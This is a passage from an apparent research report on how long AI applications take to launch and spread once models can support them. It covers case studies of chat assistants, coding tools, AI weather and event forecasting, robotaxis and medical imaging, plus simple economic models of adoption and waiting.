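Potter describes the dates as an AI's best guess, though he thinks they are mostly good enough for tentative conclusions. The list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it omits the longest waits, which are for feasible inventions that nobody has made yet. Waits may also have shortened over time without people becoming quicker to spot opportunities, because many twentieth-century inventions depended on components that were themselves new. For example, a device built around the transistor couldn't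 have been a century late by 1970.

How late the bicycle arrived depends on which machine counts as one. The dandy horse of 1817 was a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with both feet. Potter says craftsmen in antiquity could have built one, but it was not a practical way to travel. A useful bicycle needed the better manufacturing of the later nineteenth century. Hard wheels also gave a punishing ride on rough roads until John Dunlop made his air-filled tyre in 1888. The dandy horse may have been two thousand years late, but a bicycle that people would happily ride to work was probably late by a few decades at most.

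Manufacturing also explains the ballpoint pen's delay. John Loud's 1888 version worked poorly, and László Bíró is usually credited with making a useful one in 1938. Other inventions were delayed by a lack of demand. Few people wanted Elisha Otis's safety brake for elevators until steam engines or something similar made elevators common, and barbed wire had little use until ranchers needed to fence very large areas. The hypodermic needle probably had to wait for a drug worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists first produced in 1804.

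General anaesthetic came late because developing it was dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while he worked out the dose. Few people will attempt trial and error that dangerous, even without a regulator to stop them.

Wheels and suitcases had both existed for a long time when Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, applied for a patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970. Changes in how people travelled explain part of the delay, since porters had often carried travellers' bags at railway stations, while airline passengers had to take their own through long, smooth-floored terminals. But Robert Plath, an airline pilot, did not introduce the upright, long-handled version that most people now use until 1987. It is hard to name a material, type of floor or type of customer that first appeared between 1970 and 1987, so the later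 design was probably delayed because nobody had thought of it.

Potter suspects the same of the safety pin, Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes, and James Neilson's hot blast for iron furnaces. All three might have been useful earlier if someone had thought of them, though he allows there may have been good reasons for the delay. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a better-documented case. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the science and technology behind it had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them.

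If existing AI models can already support an application, the materials and infrastructure it needs are in place, so a long wait usually means that it lacks buyers or that nobody has thought of it. The product's absence from the market doesn't show which explanation is right. But Forethought has published the idea for the track-record tool, so if today's models are good enough and the tool still doesn't appear, the most likely explanation is that too few people would pay for it.

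## How soon AI applications appeared once models could support them

Recent AI applications are easier to date than old inventions, because developers often say when they finished training a model and publish tests of what it could do. The five cases here are chat assistants, coding tools, weather forecasting, forecasting political and economic events, and robotaxis. In each case, an impressive demonstration came well before a system that users could rely on. An analyst could defend the date of either one as the viability date, and this choice often affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

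Weather models and self-driving cars don't run on general models such as GPT-3, so the viability date for each is when methods and data could first support a useful version.

### Chat assistants waited although people wanted them

OpenAI gave selected developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. It launched ChatGPT 29 months later, on 30 November 2022, and by some estimates the service reached 100 million users in two months, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). If firms reliably spotted such demand, one of them should have released a similar product sooner.

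Part of the explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at conversation. It continued whatever text it received, so it might answer a question with more questions. In Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls that it was "terrible at chat" but people loved talking to it anyway on the page where developers tried it out.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, finished training at the beginning of 2022. He thought an outsider who could train GPT-3.5 further might have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT. This would have taken several rounds of editing the model's answers and training it on the results, and he couldn't remember whether OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 for such training at the time. Altman gives similar dates in *Transcript of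 Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, where he says the model had been available to developers for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT. That puts the viability date in early 2022 and the launch lag at about ten months, though any developer would have needed some of that time to build and test the application.

Altman also said that OpenAI "kept trying to get people to build it" and that nobody quite did. But OpenAI's own rules discouraged them. When the company dropped its waiting list for developers in November 2021, it still reviewed applications before they went live, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI said at the time that it expected to allow more uses as its safeguards improved. On its developer forum, one reply in the thread *Is it allowed if I use the API* said that open-ended conversation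 was not allowed, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical and legal advice. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that new rules had barred an application halfway through its development. The reply said that chatbots needed a clear business purpose or value to the user.

Anonymous forum posts are weak evidence, but they fit what happened to Jason Rohrer, a programmer who let the public create chatbots with GPT-3. Futurism reported that OpenAI told him in September 2021 to dilute the project or shut it down. If Rohrer's service counts as a usable chat assistant, such an assistant launched more than a year before ChatGPT, and OpenAI then reversed the launch.

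According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. Outside developers therefore had five weeks to launch applications without prior approval before ChatGPT appeared.

Inside OpenAI, the delay had more ordinary causes. According to Schulman, his team worked on the assistant for most of 2022. It built a web-browsing feature, which it later played down because the model already knew so much, and let friends and family try the assistant. GPT-4 finished training in August, and for a while people "forgot about chat". Roose (2023) recounts in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that an executive told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the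 first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

In the racing models, a firm hurries because a rival could launch first. OpenAI, however, had little to fear from its customers, since it decided what they could build. Google had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman remembered them as better at playing a character than at practical work such as rewriting code. Altman's interviewer, Connie Loizos, said Google had told its employees that the technology was too imperfect and could harm the company's reputation. OpenAI's staff also underestimated the product at least tenfold. A firm that greatly underestimates W, the value of an application to its maker, can pass the break-even date without noticing.

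### Weather models arrived early although forecasts are a public good

Companies built the first AI models that could compete with conventional weather forecasts. The chip maker Nvidia published FourCastNet in February 2022, Huawei published Pangu-Weather that November, and Google DeepMind published GraphCast that December. They did so even though economists usually expect firms to neglect *public goods*. A weather forecast is largely a public good because one person's use of a storm warning doesn't reduce anyone else's, and it is hard to charge everyone who benefits.

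Conventional forecasting systems use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The AI systems instead learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Later reports from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, describe the companies' models as serious competition. ECMWF also has its own AI system, AIFS. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) lists all three of the companies' models among the systems that had produced highly skilful forecasts.

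In 2023 ECMWF began publishing experimental charts from the companies' models. Its archive holds forecasts from its own model, AIFS, from February 2024, and on 25 February 2025 it put AIFS into routine operation beside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS did better than the physics-based system on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), Andrew Charlton-Perez called AIFS the first AI-based model to enter operations at a major weather centre.

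Operational use began 27 months after Pangu-Weather and 12 months after February 2024, when ECMWF had its own system running. If the experimental charts count as a launch, the lag from Pangu-Weather was less than a year.

Some of that time went into work that a research paper can leave out. ECMWF credits the staff who fitted AIFS into the systems that produce and distribute forecasts around the clock. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the developers also added limits that keep the model's output physically consistent, which substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow. So AI forecasting may have become viable later for anticipating floods than for predicting next week's temperature.

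Users who plan for unlikely but dangerous weather waited even longer. The first operational AIFS made one forecast at a time. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts, explaining that seeing the full range of possible outcomes is much more valuable to users (ECMWF, 2025).

Companies could get the most expensive ingredient of an AI weather model, its training data, for free. ECMWF had already produced ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of decades of past weather that anyone could download. ECMWF notes that AIFS still depends on ERA5 for training and on the conventional system's estimate of the current weather as a starting point. Using ERA5, a small team could train a model and compare its scores with those of the best forecasts in the world. A company could also profit from the attention without selling any forecasts. That attention was probably worth a lot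 to Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, though the companies' motives are less certain than when they published.

In both cases, access to the inputs explains the timing better than market size does. Demand for chat was enormous, but one company controlled the best model and restricted what others could do with it. Weather forecasting offered less direct revenue, but anyone could use the training data. Two cases are too few to show how general this pattern is. The companies' early work on forecasting also didn't produce a complete public service; a publicly funded centre had supplied the data and later did the operational work.

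### How much reliability users need

The time from a demonstration to a reliable product depends on how many errors users can tolerate. Suppose a system fails once in N attempts when its makers first show it, users need it to fail no more than once in M attempts, and the failure rate halves every h years. The system becomes reliable enough after

h × log₂(M/N) years.

As a hypothetical example, if the failure rate halved every year, going from one failure in 10 to one in 40 would take two years. At the same rate, going from one in 10 to one in a million would take almost 17 years.

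Coding tools fall at both ends of this range. A code completion tool suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer can easily ignore a bad suggestion. GPT-3 could write fragments of code in 2020, but in OpenAI's tests it solved none of 164 short programming problems. Codex, a version that OpenAI trained on public code, solved 29 per cent of them. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, released a preview of Copilot, a completion tool that used Codex, in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later.

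GitHub Copilot's preview came out 12 months after GPT-3. But if GPT-3 wasn't good enough to support it, the tool became viable only with Codex, probably in the first half of 2021, and launched at most a few months later. The lag after Codex was short because OpenAI trained the model with this kind of use in mind and GitHub was ready to sell it. TabNine, a smaller product, had offered completions from a GPT-2-type model since 2019, so for users content with shorter suggestions, both viability and launch arguably came earlier.

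A coding agent has to carry out a whole task, such as finding and fixing a fault across several files, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes 36 per cent of such tasks without an error. At 99 per cent per step it completes 82 per cent. (Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

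Programmers were demonstrating agents in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. AutoGPT, an experimental program, prompted the model to generate its own series of subtasks. Few people could trust such agents with real work. In late 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 fixed about 2 per cent of the bugs in a test drawn from published software. A year later, an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49 per cent of a somewhat easier subset that had been checked.

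The startup Cognition put its agent Devin on general sale in December 2024, 21 months after the first demonstrations. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Of the two viability dates considered earlier for Claude Code, late 2024 gives a lag of about two months and May 2025 gives no lag.

### An AI forecaster wins a tournament

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the chances of events for which no established numerical model exists, such as whether a government will pass a law by a certain date. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) lists two papers from February 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* and *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy*. An analyst who read only the titles would conclude that AI forecasting was already viable.

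Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, launched a benchmark in February 2026 on which its professional forecasters still beat every AI system. It projected from the trend that AI would overtake its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

Progress on other measures came at least as fast. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched *superforecasters*, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September, the first time one had done so, and that other AIs came second and fifth. These results don't directly test Metaculus's projection for its professionals, because the forecasters and questions differ.

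One win is also a noisy measure of skill, because with several AI systems and hundreds of entrants, luck helps decide who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls the recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author, who works with the forecasting startup Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind.

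Much of the improvement in AI forecasting over this period came from better general models, but specialised developers added to it. They use software that takes a model through a long research process, and some combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system paywalled data. Developers can also have a model forecast a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change their instructions and run the forecast again. A human forecaster cannot do this after learning the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems.

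Customers began using AI forecasts without proof that AI could beat the best forecasters. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders says that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, because they can act fast on anything that might make money. Some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts for trading, and it has also worked for a large American company and the British government. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a product from FutureSearch, another startup. In five minutes, the product put the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7 per cent, a forecast that will be hard to judge for some time.

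A trader can profit from forecasts that are only slightly better than the market's, but a government often needs something harder, such as an estimate of how crime would change if it cut police budgets. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on *conditional forecasts*, which estimate one event on the assumption that another happens. The systems reportedly did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed thought AI was improving but still behind the best people. AI forecasting may therefore have launched for hedge funds before it was viable for policy advice.

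### Robotaxis and the cost of rare mistakes

Robotaxis took far longer to go from demonstration to reliability. In November 2007, six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through staged city traffic in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and in October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. In 2017, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads in Arizona. It opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

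Waymo's public service opened nearly 13 years after the DARPA competition. Very little of that time was a launch lag, since a car that drives well for 60 miles may still be far more dangerous than a person. Most of it went into getting the cars to handle rare situations, such as roadworks, unusual vehicles and unpredictable people, and checking that they could. Waymo also had to map its service area in detail and run a fleet. The lag was about three years if its cars were already safe enough during the 2017 tests, and close to zero if they became safe enough only shortly before the public service opened.

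Outsiders can't easily decide between these dates, because proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. That chance doesn't fall below 5 per cent until about 250 million miles. A company can compare minor crashes much sooner, but it must assume that a car with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer deadly ones.

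Even a regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that an application will stay on the market. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a General Motors company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

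### The lags compared

The table has six rows because it separates code completion from coding agents. The reliability column also shows zero where a product may have launched before it was reliable.

| Application | First demonstration | Adequate reliability | Launch and builder | Lag from demonstration | Lag from reliability | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | June 2020 | Early 2022 to November 2022 | November 2022, OpenAI | 29 months | 0–10 months | Training for dialogue, limits on outside developers, low expectations |
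| Code completion | June 2020 | First half of 2021 | June 2021, GitHub with OpenAI | 12 months | 0–6 months | Training on code |
| Coding agents | March 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2024, Cognition | 21 months | 0–2 months | Better models |
| Weather forecasting | February 2022 | November 2022 to February 2024 | February 2025, ECMWF | 36 months | 12–27 months | Building and testing an operational system |
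| Judgmental forecasting | February 2024 | July 2026 or later | By September 2026, several startups | At most 31 months | About 0 | Better models, research software, data |
| Robotaxis | November 2007 | November 2017 to October 2020 | October 2020, Waymo | 155 months | 0–35 months | Handling rare situations, safety testing, mapping |

The median lag is about 30 months from the first demonstration and about 8 months from adequate reliability, even using the longest lag in each range. The 13-year lag for robotaxis could be cited as evidence that markets are slow, or it could be explained by the cars not being safe enough for most of that time. People who disagree about this would be disagreeing about when robotaxis became viable, rather than about how firms behave.

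The shorter lags, for coding agents and robotaxis, may be underestimates because the dates when the models became reliable enough come partly from the launches themselves. The evidence for chat and weather is better, because OpenAI's staff said when GPT-3.5 finished training and researchers published their weather models' scores long before AIFS became operational. Both cases show a wait of between ten months and a little over two years. This is consistent with Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's view that an intervention might bring an application forward by weeks to years, though ordinary development would have taken up part of each wait.

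### Applications that nobody has built

Like Potter's list of inventions, the table omits the longest waits, because it includes only applications that somebody launched. It also favours famous successes. Most of the models involved are only a few years old, so even a neglected application that became viable in 2023 can't yet have been delayed by ten years.

Averaging the lags of only the applications that have launched can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 applications become viable on the same day. The average wait for a launch is one year for 50 of them and 20 years for the other 50, and within each group, the chance that a remaining application launches stays constant over time. After five years, nearly all of the first 50 have launched but only about 11 of the others. The average lag of these 61 applications is 1.2 years, but the true average across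 all 100, including the 39 that have not launched, is 10.5 years.

The bias affects estimates of the average delay much more than it affects the figures for individual applications, such as ChatGPT's ten months. So we can't conclude from six quick launches that an application chosen for its value to society, rather than for its fame, would also launch quickly.

A fairer sample would start with a list written before the outcomes were known. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's March 2025 paper contains such a list of nine kinds of application, including automated negotiation, treaty verification, better information security and the monitoring of new pathogens. Only one of the nine, AI forecasting, appears in the table, and hedge funds pay for it. To use the list as a test, researchers would have to set a standard of usefulness for the other eight and record when each became viable and when, if ever,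 it launched.

The track-record tool for pundits shows why anyone measuring how soon applications appeared would also have to ask who can use them. Hindustan Times reports that Preseen, a forecasting company, is trying to score news pundits' records so that it can decide which of them to use in its forecasts. If it succeeds, the company will have something very like the tool, but people who read the pundits' columns still won't.

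## What slows use after launch

A single supplier can launch an AI application, but widespread use depends on thousands of decisions by potential customers. If Preseen finished its scores for pundits and put them on sale tomorrow, a newspaper would still have to decide where to print them, who would check them and who would respond to a pundit threatening to sue over a wrong one.

### What buyers still have to do

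*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) divides a company's adoption of AI into six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's data, setting up monitoring and accountability, redesigning work around it, getting employees to use it and, ideally, seeing a measurable result. Choosing the model is usually the quickest stage. Connecting it takes longer because companies often keep their records in several systems of uneven quality, and because an assistant must not show employees documents they have no right to see.

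Modest losses at each stage compound. If 61 per cent of projects got through each stage, only about 5 per cent would get through all six. Costa uses this kind of arithmetic to explain a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. But anyone can pick rates that multiply to 5 per cent, so the match is no evidence for the model. Costa also works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and so has an interest in the view that deployment is the hard part. A pilot with no measurable effect on profit or loss may also still give employees a tool they use every day.

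For a single task, checking the AI's work can cost more than the AI saves. Let s be the time the AI saves, c the time it takes to check the result, e the chance of a serious error, m the chance that the checker misses it and D the time lost to each missed error. Using the AI pays when

s > c + e × m × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI saves 30 minutes on a report and checking its work takes 10. It makes a serious error in 4 per cent of reports, and the checker misses a quarter of these. If each missed error loses the firm 10 hours, the expected loss is 6 minutes per report, and the AI still saves 14 minutes. If each loses it 100 hours, the expected loss is an hour per report, and the firm is better off without the AI.

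AI has spread much further in programming than in medicine, partly because mistakes in code are easier to catch and undo. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants. In medicine, AI systems can diagnose more accurately than physicians in some simulated cases, but they aren't yet reliable or consistent enough for real clinics. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and undo the change within minutes, whereas a doctor may not learn about a missed tumour until a year later.

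Even programmers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19 per cent on complex tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. People who use AI can also get worse at checking its output. Another study found that clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at spotting tumours without AI after three months of working with it.

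Liability can prevent the purchase of a product even when its benefits exceed its costs, because the person who saves time may not be the one who pays for errors. In some fields a regulator must also approve the product, which takes time even if nobody is trying to ban or delay it.

### Medical imaging, from accuracy to routine use

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that an AI could detect this damage in photographs. In a test on nearly 10,000 images, when set to miss as few cases as possible, it caught 97.5 per cent of the cases that a specialist should see and correctly cleared 93.4 per cent of the rest. But the test used existing photographs, so it didn't measure how well the system would work in a busy clinic.

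In a 2020 study, Emma Beede and colleagues examined how Google's system worked in clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too low. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms they couldn't make dark enough, and slow internet connections delayed the results. The system was accurate on the images it accepted, but the clinics still had to work out what to do with patients whose photographs it rejected.

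Another company, IDx, made the first system of this kind to gain approval in the United States. Its trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where staff without specialist training took the photographs. The system caught 87 per cent of patients with disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without it. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration allowed IDx to sell it for use without a doctor to interpret the images. IDx also accepted liability for the system's errors, which removed one reason for a clinic to refuse it.

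Clinics still needed someone to pay for the examination. A billing code for it took effect in January 2021, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a national price a year later. That was nearly four years after IDx's approval, more than twice the time between Google's paper and the approval.

Even then, few clinics used AI eye examinations. For a 2023 study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for these examinations by June of that year. Around 38 million Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't contain every claim, and some clinics may not bill separately, but even ten times as many examinations would be equal to less than half of one per cent of the number of people with diabetes.

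Breast cancer screening shows how much the benefit of AI can depend on reorganising the work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, whose first results Kristina Lång and colleagues published in 2023, an AI estimated each woman's risk, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. Readings fell by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers. If the hospitals had kept two readers for every scan and added the AI as a third opinion, they would have had more work.

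### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine tenths, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In August 2025, just under 10 per cent said they had used it to produce goods or services, up from 3.7 per cent in September 2023. Later in 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. The figure is low partly because every firm counts equally and most firms are small.

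The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 89 per cent said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). More than a third worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, so the survey is much better evidence about large companies than about the typical firm. Among these large organisations, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent.

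Organisations can also use AI widely without profiting from it. In the same survey, 80 per cent of those who used AI at work said it made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of respondents said it had added at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. People may overestimate their own gains, as the programmers did. Real gains can also fail to raise profit, for example if an employee finishes a report an hour early and it then waits a week for a manager's approval.

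AI use also differs by industry. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), more than 40 per cent of EU firms in information and communication, and in professional and technical services, used AI in 2025. AI use is probably further along in programming than in any other kind of work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a program that detects AI-written code to millions of contributions on GitHub, and estimated that AI wrote about 30 per cent of the Python functions that Americans contributed in late 2024. This estimate is based on submitted code, so it doesn't depend on people's memory, but it leaves out code that companies keep private and is nearly two years old.

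AI companies' records show how an organisation's use of a tool grows after adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations. The amount of text it produced for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount grew fourfold. The total therefore rose by six times its June level, and existing customers accounted for three of those six. A count of adopters would have missed their half of the increase.

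The study covers only one product and leaves out workers' personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. More text also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates the overhang from how people use ChatGPT. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as many *reasoning tokens*, the text a model writes while working out an answer, as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that they also sent more than twice as many messages. Even in organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 19 per cent of active users had never tried its data analysis tool, and 14 per cent had never used a reasoning model.

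The sevenfold figure compares two groups of users, so it doesn't measure how far either group is from getting everything the model could do for them. A person who mostly needs help with short letters may already be getting everything useful from the model. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity, and points out that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang by the value that people capture from AI, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure. Neither the sevenfold figure nor this definition covers products that nobody has launched.

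### When waiting for a better model makes sense

Some organisations that could use today's AI would still do better to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot or wait. The firm can't recover the cost of installing. When a better model comes out, a firm that has already installed a system gets only part of the improvement, because it built its software and procedures around the old model. A firm that waited or ran a pilot can see how good the new model is before it decides whether to install. The firm that ran a pilot has also become better at using AI.

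Let m be the capability of today's models, M the capability of the next ones, μ the average value the firm expects for M, and k the firm's skill at using AI. Installation costs I and raises the firm's skill by d. The installed system gets a fraction ρ of the improvement, and δ discounts the second period. Installing now is then worth

km − I + δ(k + d)[m + ρ(μ − m)].

Waiting is worth δ times the average of kM − I, with negative outcomes counted as zero because the firm can decline to install. The pilot's value is calculated the same way, but with higher skill and the pilot's cost subtracted. The table shows some of Tewari's illustrative results, in which today's capability is 1 and installation costs 2.

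| Expected capability of next models | Share of improvement an installed system gets | Value of installing now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

If an installed system gets only 20 per cent of the improvement, faster progress turns installation from a small loss into a small gain. But the pilot gains far more, so the firm has a stronger reason to delay full installation. With Tewari's numbers, a further rise in expected progress favours waiting over installing whenever a later installation has more than a 25 per cent chance of paying off. If the installed system gets 80 per cent of the improvement, faster progress never favours waiting.

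Uncertainty about the next AI model gives firms more reason to wait, as it does with other investments they can't recover. In Tewari's model, this uncertainty also favours piloting, because a firm that hasn't committed can take advantage of a good surprise and ignore a bad one.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant came out in late 2022. They attribute the cut to the value of waiting, though fear of new competitors could have had the same effect.

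Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, and chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. The main model has only two periods, so it doesn't cover the case where much better AI is always a year away. A second version allows for repeated waiting, but its formula holds only if AI's value to the firm grows at a rate below the firm's discount rate, which seems doubtful at the recent pace of progress. Competition appears only as a fixed cost of delay, so a firm losing customers to faster rivals would wait less than the table indicates.

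### Whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity

The economist Paul David gave the best-known account of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American power stations began operating in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power at the end of the century and didn't pass half until about 1920. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then use single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of production. This change often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money.

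Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country started using a technology 45 years after its invention, although the wait was shorter for newer technologies. They call this wait an adoption lag. It includes what this report calls the launch lag and leaves out much of the later spread within the country, so it would be a mistake to add 45 years to the launch date of an AI product.

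In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and their adoption, and expect organisations, laws and habits to limit how fast people adopt them. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which fits the history of AI eye examinations.

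The main argument that AI will spread quickly is that it runs on existing digital equipment, without new factories or devices, and people can use it by typing or speaking, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The personal computer took 20 years after its mass-market launch to reach most American homes, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. By mid-2025, 46 per cent of American workers used general-purpose AI, up from 30 per cent in December 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues.

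Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these comparisons ignore how much people use AI and how little it costs to try. Buying a computer in 1985 was a serious commitment, while someone who asks a free chatbot one question can count as an AI user. They cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then. But existing devices mainly let people start using AI sooner, and in David's account, factories already had electricity when they began the slow work of reorganising.

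AI may also help with its own deployment. Skilled workers worked out how to use earlier technologies in new settings, and Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could do this for itself. In an early sign of this, 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If AI can write such software, it can probably also write much of the code that connects a model to a company's records.

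Even then, models would lack the information that nobody has written down. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information, which may require costly work to modernise a company's data. They also found that the most common business uses of Anthropic's models tended to cost more than the rarer ones, which suggests that price does not hold most businesses back. Cheaper models may therefore bring forward the break-even date more than they speed up adoption.

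Expert forecasts can make the delay look longer than the evidence justifies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that the later milestone also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap can't be an estimate of the adoption lag. It probably shows how strongly the answers depend on the wording of the question.

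### Which delays profit shortens

Profit does most to shorten the steps that a company can pay for and benefit from itself. A seller wins more customers if its product connects easily to their records, so it has reason to write the connecting software and train their staff. It can also accept liability, as IDx did, or make the AI model inside its product easy to replace, which in Tewari's model weakens the case for waiting. Buyers who keep the savings have a reason to reorganise. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the organisations that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. Success with AI may also have encouraged them to redesign more.

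Money has less effect when people are waiting for evidence. The MASAI trial had to follow women for two years to find out whether AI reduced the number of cancers that appear between screenings. A richer sponsor could have started sooner or recruited faster, but it couldn't have made those cancers appear earlier. Regulators and insurers also follow their own timetables, although a company can help by giving them better evidence.

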